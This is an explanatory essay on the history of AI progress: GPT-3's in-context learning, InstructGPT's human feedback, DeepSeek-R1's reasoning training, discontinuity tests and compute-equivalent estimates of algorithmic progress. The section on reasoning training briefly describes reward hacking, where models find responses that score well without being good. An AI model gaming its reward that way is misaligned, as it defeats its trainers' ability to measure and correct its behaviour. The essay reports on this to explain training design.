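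GPT-2 could do some of this, but not well. On CoQA, which tests answers to questions in a conversation, it scored 55 out of 100, more than 35 points behind the best systems. GPT-3 scored 81.5 with instructions alone and 85 with examples in the prompt. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it got 64.3% right with no examples, 68% with one and 71.2% with many, the last of which matched the best fine-tuned systems working under the same conditions. It did poorly on some other tests, including one that asks whether one sentence follows from another. Brown and colleagues leave open whether the model really learns a task from the prompt or recognises one from its training.

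"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" describes GPT-3's method as a "relatively straightforward" enlargement of GPT-2's, so GPT-3 has very little claim to a new mechanism. The paper added evidence from eight models, with 125 million to 175 billion weights, that the benefit of examples in the prompt generally grew with size.

### Training on human feedback

A model that predicts web text well isn't necessarily helpful. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, because web pages often do. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of 40 contractors.

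1. Contractors wrote good responses to prompts, most of which they had also written themselves. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with these demonstrations.
2. The model produced several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked them. The team then trained a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the responses that people preferred. If response A scores *r*ₐ and response B scores *r*ᵦ, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + *e*^(*r*ᵦ − *r*ₐ)). A lead of one point thus means a 73% chance.
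3. The model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. Reinforcement learning is training by reward, without showing the model a correct answer to copy.

The contractors preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the full GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had a prompt designed to help it follow instructions. The prompt closed part of the gap, which suggests that human feedback worked partly by making existing abilities easier to reach. But feedback also made the model less likely to make things up. On tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the given text, InstructGPT did so 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

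The method is about five years older than this paper, although Morris says that, to his knowledge, it began here. Ouyang and colleagues trace it to work from 2017 that used people's preferences to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. Others applied it to summarizing text in 2019 and 2020. Ouyang and colleagues' new step was to apply it to the full range of customers' requests, and they call their work a direct application of the existing technique.

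### Reasoning training

Reasoning training also uses reinforcement learning, but the reward comes from checking the model's answer. OpenAI released the first well-known example, o1, in 2024 without publishing its full recipe. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which also covers R1-Zero, an experimental model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

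For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts, each with its reasoning first and its answer after. A program compared a mathematical answer with the known solution, or ran a piece of code on a set of test cases. Each attempt earned a reward for being correct, plus another for keeping to the required format. The training then compared the attempts with one another:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

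Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for attempt *i*. Training makes the words of an attempt more likely if *A*ᵢ is positive and less likely if it's negative. Suppose, leaving out the format reward, that four of 16 attempts are right and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. The method therefore works only if the starting model already solves some of the problems.

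At the start of reinforcement learning, the model solved 15.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition. By the end it solved 77.9%, or 86.7% when it took the most common of several answers. Its solutions also became much longer, and it began to recheck its steps and try other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of this during the reinforcement learning.

A checker tests whether an answer is correct rather than whether people like it. The reward model in InstructGPT is a network trained to predict what people like, and a model under long training tends to find responses that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models on reasoning problems for this reason. A fixed rule that compares two numbers leaves far less to exploit. It also takes little compute, and it can reward a solution that no contractor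 would have thought of. But it works only for questions with answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics and code, and it doesn't test whether the reasoning behind a right answer was sound.

R1, the model DeepSeek built for general use, therefore combines the two kinds of reward. Its training began with a few thousand written examples of reasoning, because R1-Zero's text was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how DeepSeek added preference rewards only in the second round of reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, they were used only in the last 400 of that round's 1,700 steps, because using them for more steps led to reward hacking. For helpfulness, DeepSeek had one of its earlier models compare the responses instead of using ordinary human ratings.

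Earlier work is again easy to find. Reinforcement learning of this type goes back to at least 1992, according to Morris, and DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 from the results of its own games, a fully checkable reward. In 2022 researchers found that language models solved more problems when the prompt contained worked solutions, or just the words "Let's think step by step". DeepSeek claims to have newly shown that a large language model could develop long, self-correcting solutions without human examples of reasoning to imitate. That seems fair for the reinforcement learning stage, but the underlying model had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which presumably included people working through problems.

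### New data or new ideas

Morris classes AlexNet and pretraining as supervised learning, in which the right answer is known, and the other two as reinforcement learning. He says one can reasonably argue that all the underlying mechanisms existed by the 1990s. He thinks the new part each time was that models could learn from a source nobody had used at scale.

| Advance | New source, according to Morris | Earlier use of that source |
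|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet's labelled photographs | Contest entries in 2010 and 2011 |
| Transformer language models | Text from the web | Pretrained recurrent networks |
| Human feedback | People's judgements of text | Summaries, 2019 |
| Reasoning training | Programs that check answers | Go programs that learned from wins |

The earlier uses don't refute Morris, because most were small or narrow, but they do show that a data source can be available for years before anyone gets much out of it. Maths problems with known answers are older than computers, but reinforcement learning on them needed a model that could already solve enough of them for the reward to have something to reinforce. ImageNet is an equally serious problem for his argument, because the contestants who used hand-designed features had the same photographs and still lost badly to AlexNet. Morris himself writes that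 AlexNet "unlocked" ImageNet, which more or less concedes that the method contributed.

He answers that another method would have done it too. Without the transformer, researchers might have settled for recurrent networks or for state-space models, which carry information along a sequence in a different way. As evidence, he describes a team that spent about a year adjusting a state-space model until it performed roughly as well as a transformer on the same data. James Betker, who trained generative models at OpenAI, goes further, writing that nearly all sufficiently large models end up at the same point if they are trained long enough on the same dataset, so that the dataset alone determines how they behave.

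This is decent evidence that the transformer was replaceable, but weaker evidence that it was unimportant. The team that built the state-space model had a working transformer to aim for, while the first team had no such target. Betker is also reporting an impression from his own work, without measurements, and he makes an exception for efficiency. He regards everything other than the data as a means of applying computing power to it efficiently. With a limited budget, a method's efficiency can determine whether anyone uses the data at all, even if a slower method would eventually reach the same result. A replaceable idea can also be new when it is first found, even if someone else would soon have found it.

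One reply to Morris is that combining old parts can create an ability that none of them had. Attention, residual connections and next-word prediction all existed by 2017, and none of them alone could learn a translation task from three examples in a prompt. That's true, but any machine can do things its parts can't, so the reply isn't much use unless it's more specific. In the GPT-3 experiments, Brown and colleagues' small models had the same parts in the same arrangement as the large one but gained much less from examples in the prompt, so while the combination may have been necessary, most of the improvement came with size.

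This strengthens another reply, that getting an idea to work at scale is itself a discovery. In 2020 it was unclear whether in-context learning would ever be useful. Brown and colleagues called it "plausible" that the ability would grow with scale, and noted that GPT-2's results were far behind those of fine-tuning. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, records that participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. One compared the work to particle accelerator experiments, because it took teams with different skills. AlexNet settled a similar question, whether a network could learn to classify natural images from labelled examples alone. According to Krizhevsky and colleagues, most vision researchers had assumed that it could not.

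A sceptic can answer that finding out what a method does at a larger scale is a discovery about the method and doesn't create a new one. That seems right. Physicists count it as a discovery when an experiment confirms something that people seriously doubted, and GPT-3 is a discovery in that sense, but it isn't a new learning principle. Morris is therefore mostly right that the ideas were old, but wrong to infer that data made nearly all the difference.

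### What a novelty test can settle

In *There's Only One Idea In AI*, Bram Cohen, the programmer who created BitTorrent, looks at much the same history and counts one idea. He says the central problem was training networks deeper than two layers, and the solution was to use functions like the rectified linear unit, which keep the error signal from fading. He thinks someone could have written a paper on this solution in 1995 and advanced the field by decades. But the functions he recommends include the sigmoid, whose shallow slope was part of the original problem. The 1995 date is doubtful too, because Krizhevsky and colleagues say deep networks also needed far more labelled data and computation than anyone had in the twentieth century.

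Cohen counts one and Morris counts four mainly because the count depends on how finely one describes the method, as it does with Dosi's technological paradigms. All four candidates adjust the weights of a layered network to reduce an error or increase a reward, so a broad description makes them look like one method. A detailed description shows something new in each, but it would do the same for almost any published paper.

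Once someone has chosen the level of detail, a novelty test can correct claims of invention, such as Morris's date for human feedback. It can also rule out the highest of the three levels of change, a new learning principle, because none of the four candidates replaces deep learning, however impressive the results. At the middle level, it can identify what to credit in each candidate: a new data source for AlexNet, a new architecture and a general first stage of training for the transformer models, and a new training signal for each of the other two.

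Identifying what was new in each candidate can't show whether the new part mattered. The AlexNet paper ranked the rectified linear unit, which came from earlier work, as the most important feature of its architecture. Local response normalization, which damps units with active neighbours, was more original, but later networks mostly dropped it. Requiring an idea with no precursors would also rule out backpropagation and the 2006 method.

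## Testing whether performance broke from its trend

If the new part of a method mattered, results should have improved faster after people started using it than before. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) measures how many years earlier a result arrived than expected from the earlier trend. It covers pyramids, ships and superconductors as well as AI, so it also gives a rough idea of how often technologies jump ahead of their trends.

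### Counting years of progress

The method needs a metric with a history, such as the speed of the fastest Atlantic crossing. The researchers fit a straight line or an exponential curve to the earlier records, which gives them the old rate of progress. They then compare each new record with the one before it:

*D* = (*y*₁ − *y*₀) / *r* − *t*

Here *y*₀ is the last record, *y*₁ is the new one, *t* is the number of years between them, and *r* is the old rate per year. The division converts the improvement into years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting *t* removes the expected progress, which leaves *D*, the size of the discontinuity in years. Suppose a record stood at 600 units and had been rising by 2 units a year, and five years later someone reached 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

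AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large. It calls a discontinuity "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point falls outside any plausible continuation. Deciding which discontinuities are robust takes judgement and makes a big difference to the totals.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on 37 technological trends (38 by another of its counts). Ten events produced large robust discontinuities, among them the Pyramid of Djoser, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, nuclear weapons, and a superconductor discovered in 1987. Another five events produced moderate robust discontinuities. A further 48 put some metric at least ten years ahead of its trend, but those trends were too noisy, short or irregular for this to mean much. Neither of the two AI trends, chess ratings and ImageNet errors,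 contained a jump of ten years or more.

About a third of the trends had at least one large robust discontinuity. That overstates how common such discontinuities are, because AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain one. Even in these trends, only 1.4% of new data points were large robust discontinuities.

### Why AlexNet fell short of ten years

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* takes its error rates from a paper by the ImageNet contest's organisers. The best entries got 28.2% of images wrong in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and, with AlexNet, 16.4% in 2012. The error fell by 2.4 percentage points in the first year and 9.4 in the second. At the 2010–2011 rate, a 9.4-point fall would have taken 9.4 / 2.4 = 3.9 years. It took one year, so AlexNet was 2.9 years ahead of the trend, which is the size of the discontinuity.

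Percentage points are a poor unit here, since getting from 50% wrong to 49% is presumably much easier than getting from 2% to 1%. AI Impacts prefers two other scales. A logarithm counts how many times the error has halved. The reciprocal of the error gives the number of images a program gets through per mistake, which rose from 3.5 in 2010 to 3.9 in 2011 and 6.1 in 2012. The same three results then give three answers:

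| Scale | Gain, 2010 to 2011 | Gain, 2011 to 2012 | Discontinuity | Error needed in 2012 for a ten-year jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points of error | 2.4 | 9.4 | 2.9 years | Below zero |
| Halvings of the error | 0.13 | 0.65 | 4.1 years | 9.7% |
| Images per mistake | 0.33 | 2.22 | 5.7 years | 13.3% |

The last column shows much of why AlexNet, the most famous result in the field, missed the threshold. A ten-year jump in one year means eleven years of progress, and eleven years at 2.4 points is 26.4 points. Only 25.8 points of error were left, so even a program that made no errors would have missed it. The threshold was reachable on the other two scales, but AlexNet would have had to improve on the 2011 winner by considerably more than it did.

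A more basic problem is that the old rate of progress comes from a single year of change, the difference between the winning entries of 2010 and 2011. If the 2010 winner had got 27.2% of images wrong instead of 28.2%, AlexNet would have been a ten-year discontinuity in images per mistake. The 2012 runner-up, about ten points behind AlexNet, did no better than the 2011 winner, so estimating the old methods' progress from those two entries would give a rate of roughly zero. AlexNet's jump would then equal an arbitrarily large number of years of progress at the old rate.

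AI Impacts acknowledges that the shape of the curve before AlexNet is "entirely ambiguous", so this study doesn't prove that 2012 was ordinary. AlexNet gained about four times as many points in a year as the whole field had gained the year before, but the record is too short to say how unusual that was.

### A jump or a steeper slope

A new method can also matter by speeding up later progress. When AI Impacts treated all land speed records as one trend, the first jet-propelled cars did not produce a jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate. But around the time they arrived, the record went from rising by 1.8 miles per hour a year to rising by 164. A change in slope may not be visible at first but can make an enormous difference after ten years, while a jump alone leaves the rate of later progress unchanged.

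Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, someone who has just seen a discontinuity should expect more fast progress to follow.

The record of language model performance is now long enough to look for both. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Most single benchmarks are too hard for early models or too easy for later ones, so a combined index can cover more years. Epoch sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

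Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and fitted two connected straight lines to the best score at each date. The lines fit best when they met on 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before then and 15.5 points a year afterwards, hence the widely quoted 90% acceleration. Only 17 models set a record, so the estimate is uncertain, and the speed-up could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times. When Epoch AI randomly resampled the data many times, the bent line beat a single straight one in 80% to 90% of cases, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra parameters. But the analysis did not compare the bent line with a smooth exponential curve, which would explain the speed-up without any particular change in April 2024.

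The date of the bend is also a little odd, because it falls five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. The 90% interval for the bend ends on 19 August, shortly before the release. This may be because the fitting method required the two lines to meet, so a sudden jump in September could only show up as a bend that started earlier.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) dropped that restriction and fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. It tested eight trend shapes by how well each predicted later data. The two separate lines predicted best on three of four metrics. They showed a one-off jump for reasoning models, followed by progress two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

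The same comparison, using data from 1 September 2026, separates the jump from the change in slope. Epoch AI finds that record-setting reasoning models gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. On the day o1-preview came out in September 2024, the reasoning trend line was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at about 132.6, a jump of 4.7 points. By 9 June 2026 the reasoning line had reached 162, while the non-reasoning line would have been near 144 if it had continued unchanged. Roughly three quarters of that 18-point gap comes from the steeper slope, which a test only for a jump in September 2024 would have missed.

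### One model against four baselines

The years-of-progress calculation for a single model depends heavily on where the earlier trend begins. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record at 130.0 when o1-preview arrived twelve weeks (0.23 years) later with 135.8, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 scores. (o1-mini, released the same day, did slightly better at 136.6.)

The obvious baseline is the series of record-setting models that began with GPT-4, which scored 126.2 in March 2023. Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record rose by 3.8 points in 1.27 years, or 3.0 points a year. The discontinuity is then 5.8 / 3.0 − 0.23, or about 1.7 years.

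The alternative is the rate of 8.3 points a year that Epoch AI fitted to the period before April 2024. That fit used an earlier edition of the scores, in which o1-preview had 135.2, so the matching calculation is 5.2 / 8.3 − 0.23. This comes to 0.4 years, or five months. Two other baselines are about as easy to defend:

| Baseline | Old rate, points a year | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| Record-setters from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 20 months |
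| Fitted line for non-reasoning models, 2023 to 2025 | 6.4 | 8 months |
| Fitted line before April 2024, with data from December 2021 | 8.3 | 5 months |
| Record-setters from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4 | 3 months |

GPT-4 causes most of the disagreement. It led the index for about a year, longer than Epoch AI has found for any model since. A baseline that starts with GPT-4 therefore begins with a long flat stretch, which makes the old rate look slow and the next jump look big. A baseline that starts with Claude 3 Opus, which overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, leaves out the flat stretch and covers only the faster gains that followed. The longer fit includes the large gain that GPT-4 made over its predecessors. The line for non-reasoning models includes some released after o1-preview, so it isn't strictly an earlier trend.

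The longer fits seem preferable to the two short ones, and they put o1-preview five to eight months ahead of trend. None of the four fits puts it close to ten years ahead. Even at the slowest rate, a ten-year lead would have required a score of about 161, which no model reached until GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026.

This result reflects the threshold as much as the model. A ten-year minimum is sensible for building heights, where the record goes back millennia, but language models have changed so quickly that a ten-year jump would have to skip several generations of them. Someone who applies this test to AI should probably set a lower threshold before calculating the size of the jump.

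### How the test misleads

The choice of metric can create a jump or hide one. According to AI Impacts, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was a 2,085-year discontinuity in the speed of sending a 140-character message. But the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, and Grace points out that a letter sent by ship would have been faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. She also found that narrow features of products, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 discontinuities per trend, compared with 0.7 for other metrics. Engineers can usually improve one feature a lot by giving up others.

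Similarly, the 2024 acceleration may have been smaller on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Three of the four metrics in Epoch AI's 2026 report accelerated, and these rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and where the laboratories have concentrated their reinforcement learning. The fourth, based on a benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. WeirdML V2 gives a model five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools. It is weak evidence, though, because it has only about a year of results from before the reasoning models.

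The choice of scale also matters, and not only for AlexNet. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which rises towards infinity at a fixed date and fits the earlier data better. The essay *General capability* makes a related complaint about Epoch's index, which it compares to IQ. Going from 85 to 100 needn't be the same increase in ability as going from 115 to 130, because the spacing depends on the statistical model's assumptions. Converting points into years doesn't solve this. Doubling every score leaves the answer unchanged, but stretching only the top of the scale can turn steady progress into an acceleration.

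Benchmarks also can't show much improvement once scores are close to the maximum. Florence, an image model from Microsoft, got more than 99% of ImageNet's pictures right within five guesses. Some of the remaining errors are probably mistakes in the labels, so even a far better model could gain only a fraction of a point. Florence also reached 97% without training on ImageNet's own examples. The lower score arguably reflects a bigger change in how people build image recognisers, but it would look like a decline on a chart of record scores.

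A jump may also be due to more spending. The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, cost around 23 billion dollars in 2018 prices, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. It also used new physics, so Grace can't attribute the jump to either alone. The same problem arises in AI, where GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2. Epoch AI notes that around the time the first reasoning models appeared, developers were also increasing the computing power that models use to answer each question. A trend line combines the effects of new methods and greater resources. Separating them requires estimating the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute the old method would need to match the new one.

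The opposite error can arise when researchers publish in small steps. In *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, Ryan Greenblatt cites batch normalisation, a technique that keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range. Removing it from image networks built several years later would have made them much worse, even after retuning. Yet the paper that introduced it lowered the record ImageNet error only from 4.94% to 4.82%. Greenblatt suspects that the researchers stopped tuning once they beat the record because that was enough for a paper. He can't show that this was the reason, and he thinks residual connections were an exception because they beat the record by a wide margin.

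Companies have a similar reason to release models often. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, the lead on Epoch's index changed 17 times, and a typical leader lasted about seven weeks. At 14 points a year, seven weeks of progress is less than two points. If a company saved up a year of improvements and released them together, it would appear to have made a breakthrough, even though the same improvements released every other month would appear to follow the trend.

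### New paradigms without jumps, and jumps without new paradigms

Penicillin is one of the most celebrated discoveries in medicine. Grace's team looked for its effect on syphilis, an important early use, and found no discontinuity of even ten years in American cases or deaths. An effective drug already existed, and penicillin doesn't seem to have worked much better in patients who took their treatment. Its main advantage was that it was much less unpleasant to take. A new method can replace an old one because it is easier, cheaper, or works in more places, even if it improves the recorded outcome only a little.

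A record can also jump long after the invention that made the jump possible. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, but ships held the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919 because no aeroplane could fly that far. The first one that could crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. The jump was so large because aeroplanes had been getting faster for 16 years, and the Atlantic record didn't reflect that progress. Anyone who had plotted the speed and range of aeroplanes separately could have predicted the jump.

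Deep networks had a milder version of this history. No trend test would have detected the 2006 network's narrow lead on handwritten digits, and someone who followed only the ImageNet record would have missed deep networks' wins elsewhere before AlexNet. Plotting a new method's own progress, including on tests where it still loses, would give an earlier warning than waiting for it to set the record on the main benchmark.

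The Great Eastern is the clearest case of a jump without a new paradigm. It weighed roughly five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because Brunel thought a giant ship was a good idea. It lost money for years, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. The Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells about 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile. It was inaccurate, carried a small payload and wore out its barrels quickly. Grace suspects that such a gun had been possible for some time and that nobody had wanted one.

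AI companies could produce a one-off record like the Paris Gun's by spending heavily on one prestigious benchmark at the expense of everything else. Such a result is hard to recognise on the day, but easier a year later. After the 1987 superconductor, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41, because other researchers could look for similar materials. The first reasoning models resemble the superconductor more than the gun. By June 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had each set records on Epoch's index with reasoning models of their own, and the record was still rising at the faster rate. That makes a one-off stunt unlikely, but the faster trend could also come from all the companies spending more.

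## Separating better methods from more computing power

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses an estimate that the compute used to train language models grew roughly a million-fold between 2014 and 2023. Models would have improved with that much more compute even without new methods. The compute-equivalent gain separates that improvement from the improvement due to new methods.

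### A gain that depends on the budget

Suppose the old method reaches some level of performance with training compute *C*, and the new method reaches the same level with *C*/*f*(*C*). The compute-equivalent gain is *f*(*C*). If the old method needs 10¹⁸ FLOP and the new one needs 10¹⁷, the gain at the old method's budget is 10.

People often quote a gain as a single number, which assumes that *f* is the same at every compute budget. Some improvements do save the same fraction of compute on small and large models. Others save a larger fraction as the budget grows, so a tenfold gain on a small model could be a hundredfold gain on a large one. Distinguishing the two kinds requires tests at more than one budget.

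The gain also depends on how one measures performance. Training on human feedback was equivalent to an enormous increase in compute if the measure is human preference, since people preferred a small InstructGPT to a far larger GPT-3, but to roughly no increase if the measure is how well a model predicts web text. If the old method stops improving before it matches the new one, no amount of compute is enough and *f* is undefined. This may be true of the hand-designed image features that AlexNet beat, which makes the test hard to apply to 2012. The test works best for pretraining, where researchers can compare the same prediction error across many models.

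### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho and colleagues collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula for the prediction error *L*:

*L* = *A* / (*N* · e^(*at*))^α + *B* / (*D* · e^(*bt*))^β

Here *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens and *t* is the date in years. The exponents α and β determine how quickly the error falls as models and datasets grow. The rates *a* and *b* measure how fast improved methods make each weight and each token more effective. The fit implies that the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

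Extrapolating estimates like these from 2014 to 2023 gave a gain of about 22,000-fold. Later work often dates this gain from 2012, when the data begin. Ho and colleagues called the extrapolation naive because their data showed no gain as large as 10,000-fold. The interval for the halving time also implies a very wide range of gains. If the computing power needed halves every 14.3 months, the gain over nine years is about 190-fold, but if it halves every 4.5 months, the gain is nearly 17 million-fold.

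The transformer's own gain was an estimated 7.2-fold, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. That would be about a fifth of the total gain, measured in logarithms because gains multiply. On these figures, the transformer was worth nearly two years of ordinary progress.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that the total may be far too high. Some laboratories have better methods than others at any given date, but the formula treats them all as equally good. A laboratory also probably takes its methods into account when it decides how much data to use. If laboratories with better methods use less data, small datasets will be paired with surprisingly good models. The fit then underestimates the effect of data and attributes to the passage of time improvements that came from extra data.

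There is some evidence that this happened. Controlled experiments put β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit put it at about 0.04. Whitfill's rough estimate is that the fitted rate of progress could be nine times too high. Dividing the rate by nine throughout would shrink the estimate from 22,000 to about three. But the fitted rate could also be too low, if the laboratories with the best methods also have the largest datasets. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated at 93% when better methods were paired with less data, and at 16.5% when they were paired with more. Ho and colleagues attributed their low β to the size of the models in their dataset.

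Anson Ho, the first author of the original estimate, called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). But his own best guess rose to a tenfold gain a year once all later stages of training are included, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. It's hard to see how historical records alone could settle the question. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated the rate directly from pairs of models, but its range was also very wide, and it had too few models to check whether gains grow with compute.

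### Removing one component at a time

Experiments avoid Whitfill's problem because the researcher decides how much compute each method gets. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started with a small modern transformer with 3.6 million weights. They replaced one component at a time with an older version, retuned the size of the training steps, and recorded how much more compute the network needed to reach a prediction error of 5.3.

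| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer's operation | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight | Ordinary gradient steps | 1.67 |
| Rotary codes for word position | The 2017 transformer's codes | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for shrinking the steps | Older schedules | Under 1.05 |

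Multiplying such gains overstates their combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once to approximate an early transformer, the modern version's gain was 1.33, not the 3.55 they would have got by multiplying the separate gains. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the kind of recurrent network that dominated language modelling before 2017. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but the combined gain was only 7.9.

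Their explanation is that parts which developed together depend on one another. A Model T engine would probably do worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so testing it there exaggerates how much engines have improved. Any history of AI that assigns a gain to each invention and multiplies the gains together may mislead for the same reason.

A gain of 7.9 is also far below 22,000. Published estimates add a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their weights for each token, up to 3 for better datasets, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained. But 7.9 alone is more than the threefold total that the harshest version of Whitfill's correction would imply, so that version probably goes too far.

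### Why the transformer's advantage grows

To look for the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to about 20 million weights for LSTMs and 29 million for transformers. They subtracted 1.9 from every error, their estimate of the part that no model can remove because text is never fully predictable. What remained fell along a smooth curve as compute increased:

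- LSTM: *L* − 1.9 = 39.7 · *C*^(−0.067)
- Modern transformer: *L* − 1.9 = 86.2 · *C*^(−0.093)

The transformer has the larger exponent, so its error falls faster. To get the compute-equivalent gain, set the LSTM's error at compute *C* equal to the transformer's error at *C*/*f*(*C*) and solve for *f*:

*f*(*C*) ∝ *C*^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ *C*^0.28

Every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore nearly doubles the transformer's advantage. The early transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, so the changes made to transformers after 2017 give an almost constant gain as compute grows. If the small difference between the exponents is real, it would increase that gain by less than a factor of two over five orders of magnitude of compute.

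| Point of comparison | Advantage over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| Error of 5.3 | 7.9 |
| Error of 4.4 | 29 |
| Compute typical of 2017 | About 77 |
| Compute typical of 2023 | 352 |

The first three figures are for the modern transformer. The last is for an early transformer whose developers also divided their compute badly between model size and data, as explained below. (Earlier versions of the paper have 6.3 and 26 where the current one has 7.9 and 29, and those figures still circulate.)

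The figure for 2017 seems reasonable. An older experiment by Hernandez and Brown, which Ho and colleagues cite, found that a transformer needed 61 times less compute than a 2014 recurrent system to translate equally well. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also separates improvements that depend on scale from those that don't. In its small test model, the scale-dependent ones had no effect or slightly hurt performance, so *f* can start below 1.

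### Working out the shares

Gundlach and colleagues identify one other change whose value grows with compute. Training compute is about 6 × *N* × *D*, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a bigger model and more data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in compute into model size. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model about 5.4 times as big and use 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow about equally, so the same tenfold increase would multiply each by roughly 3.2. They demonstrated this with a model named Chinchilla, so the change is called Chinchilla rebalancing.

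The two rules give similar results at the scales Kaplan's team tested, but they diverge on larger models. At 2023 levels of compute, rebalancing gives a 3.7-fold gain. This figure assumes that developers actually followed the first rule and then switched to the second, which Gundlach and colleagues say is unclear for many models.

Multiplying everything together gives a total gain of about 3,360 over the LSTM at 2023 compute. The transformer's share is

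ln 352 / ln 3,360 = 5.86 / 8.12 = 72%

Logarithms are the natural way to divide a product among its factors. A 3,360-fold gain is 11.7 doublings, and the transformer accounts for about 8.5 of them.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Natural logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 5.86 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 | 1.31 | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 | 0.96 | 12% |
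| Total | 3,360 | 8.12 | 100% |

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88%. The remaining factor of 2.6 includes the factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts networks, so all the other refinements together contribute a factor of only about 1.3.

This is very different from Ho and colleagues' result, in which the transformer accounted for about a fifth of the progress. Their formula gave transformers a nearly constant advantage. If the real advantage grew with budgets, the fit would probably have counted that growth as part of the general trend over time. Some of what looked like a steady stream of new ideas may therefore have been the growing benefit of one idea from 2017. The new total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. The difference could come from better data, many small inventions that nobody tested, or errors in either estimate.

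### Different baselines, different rates of progress

If a company trained a mixture-of-experts transformer of the same design every year, while its training compute grew at the historical rate of about fourfold a year, its compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM would rise by about 63% a year, because the gap between the two architectures widens as compute grows. Its gain over an ordinary transformer, which uses all its weights for every token, would stay at 2, so that comparison would show no progress.

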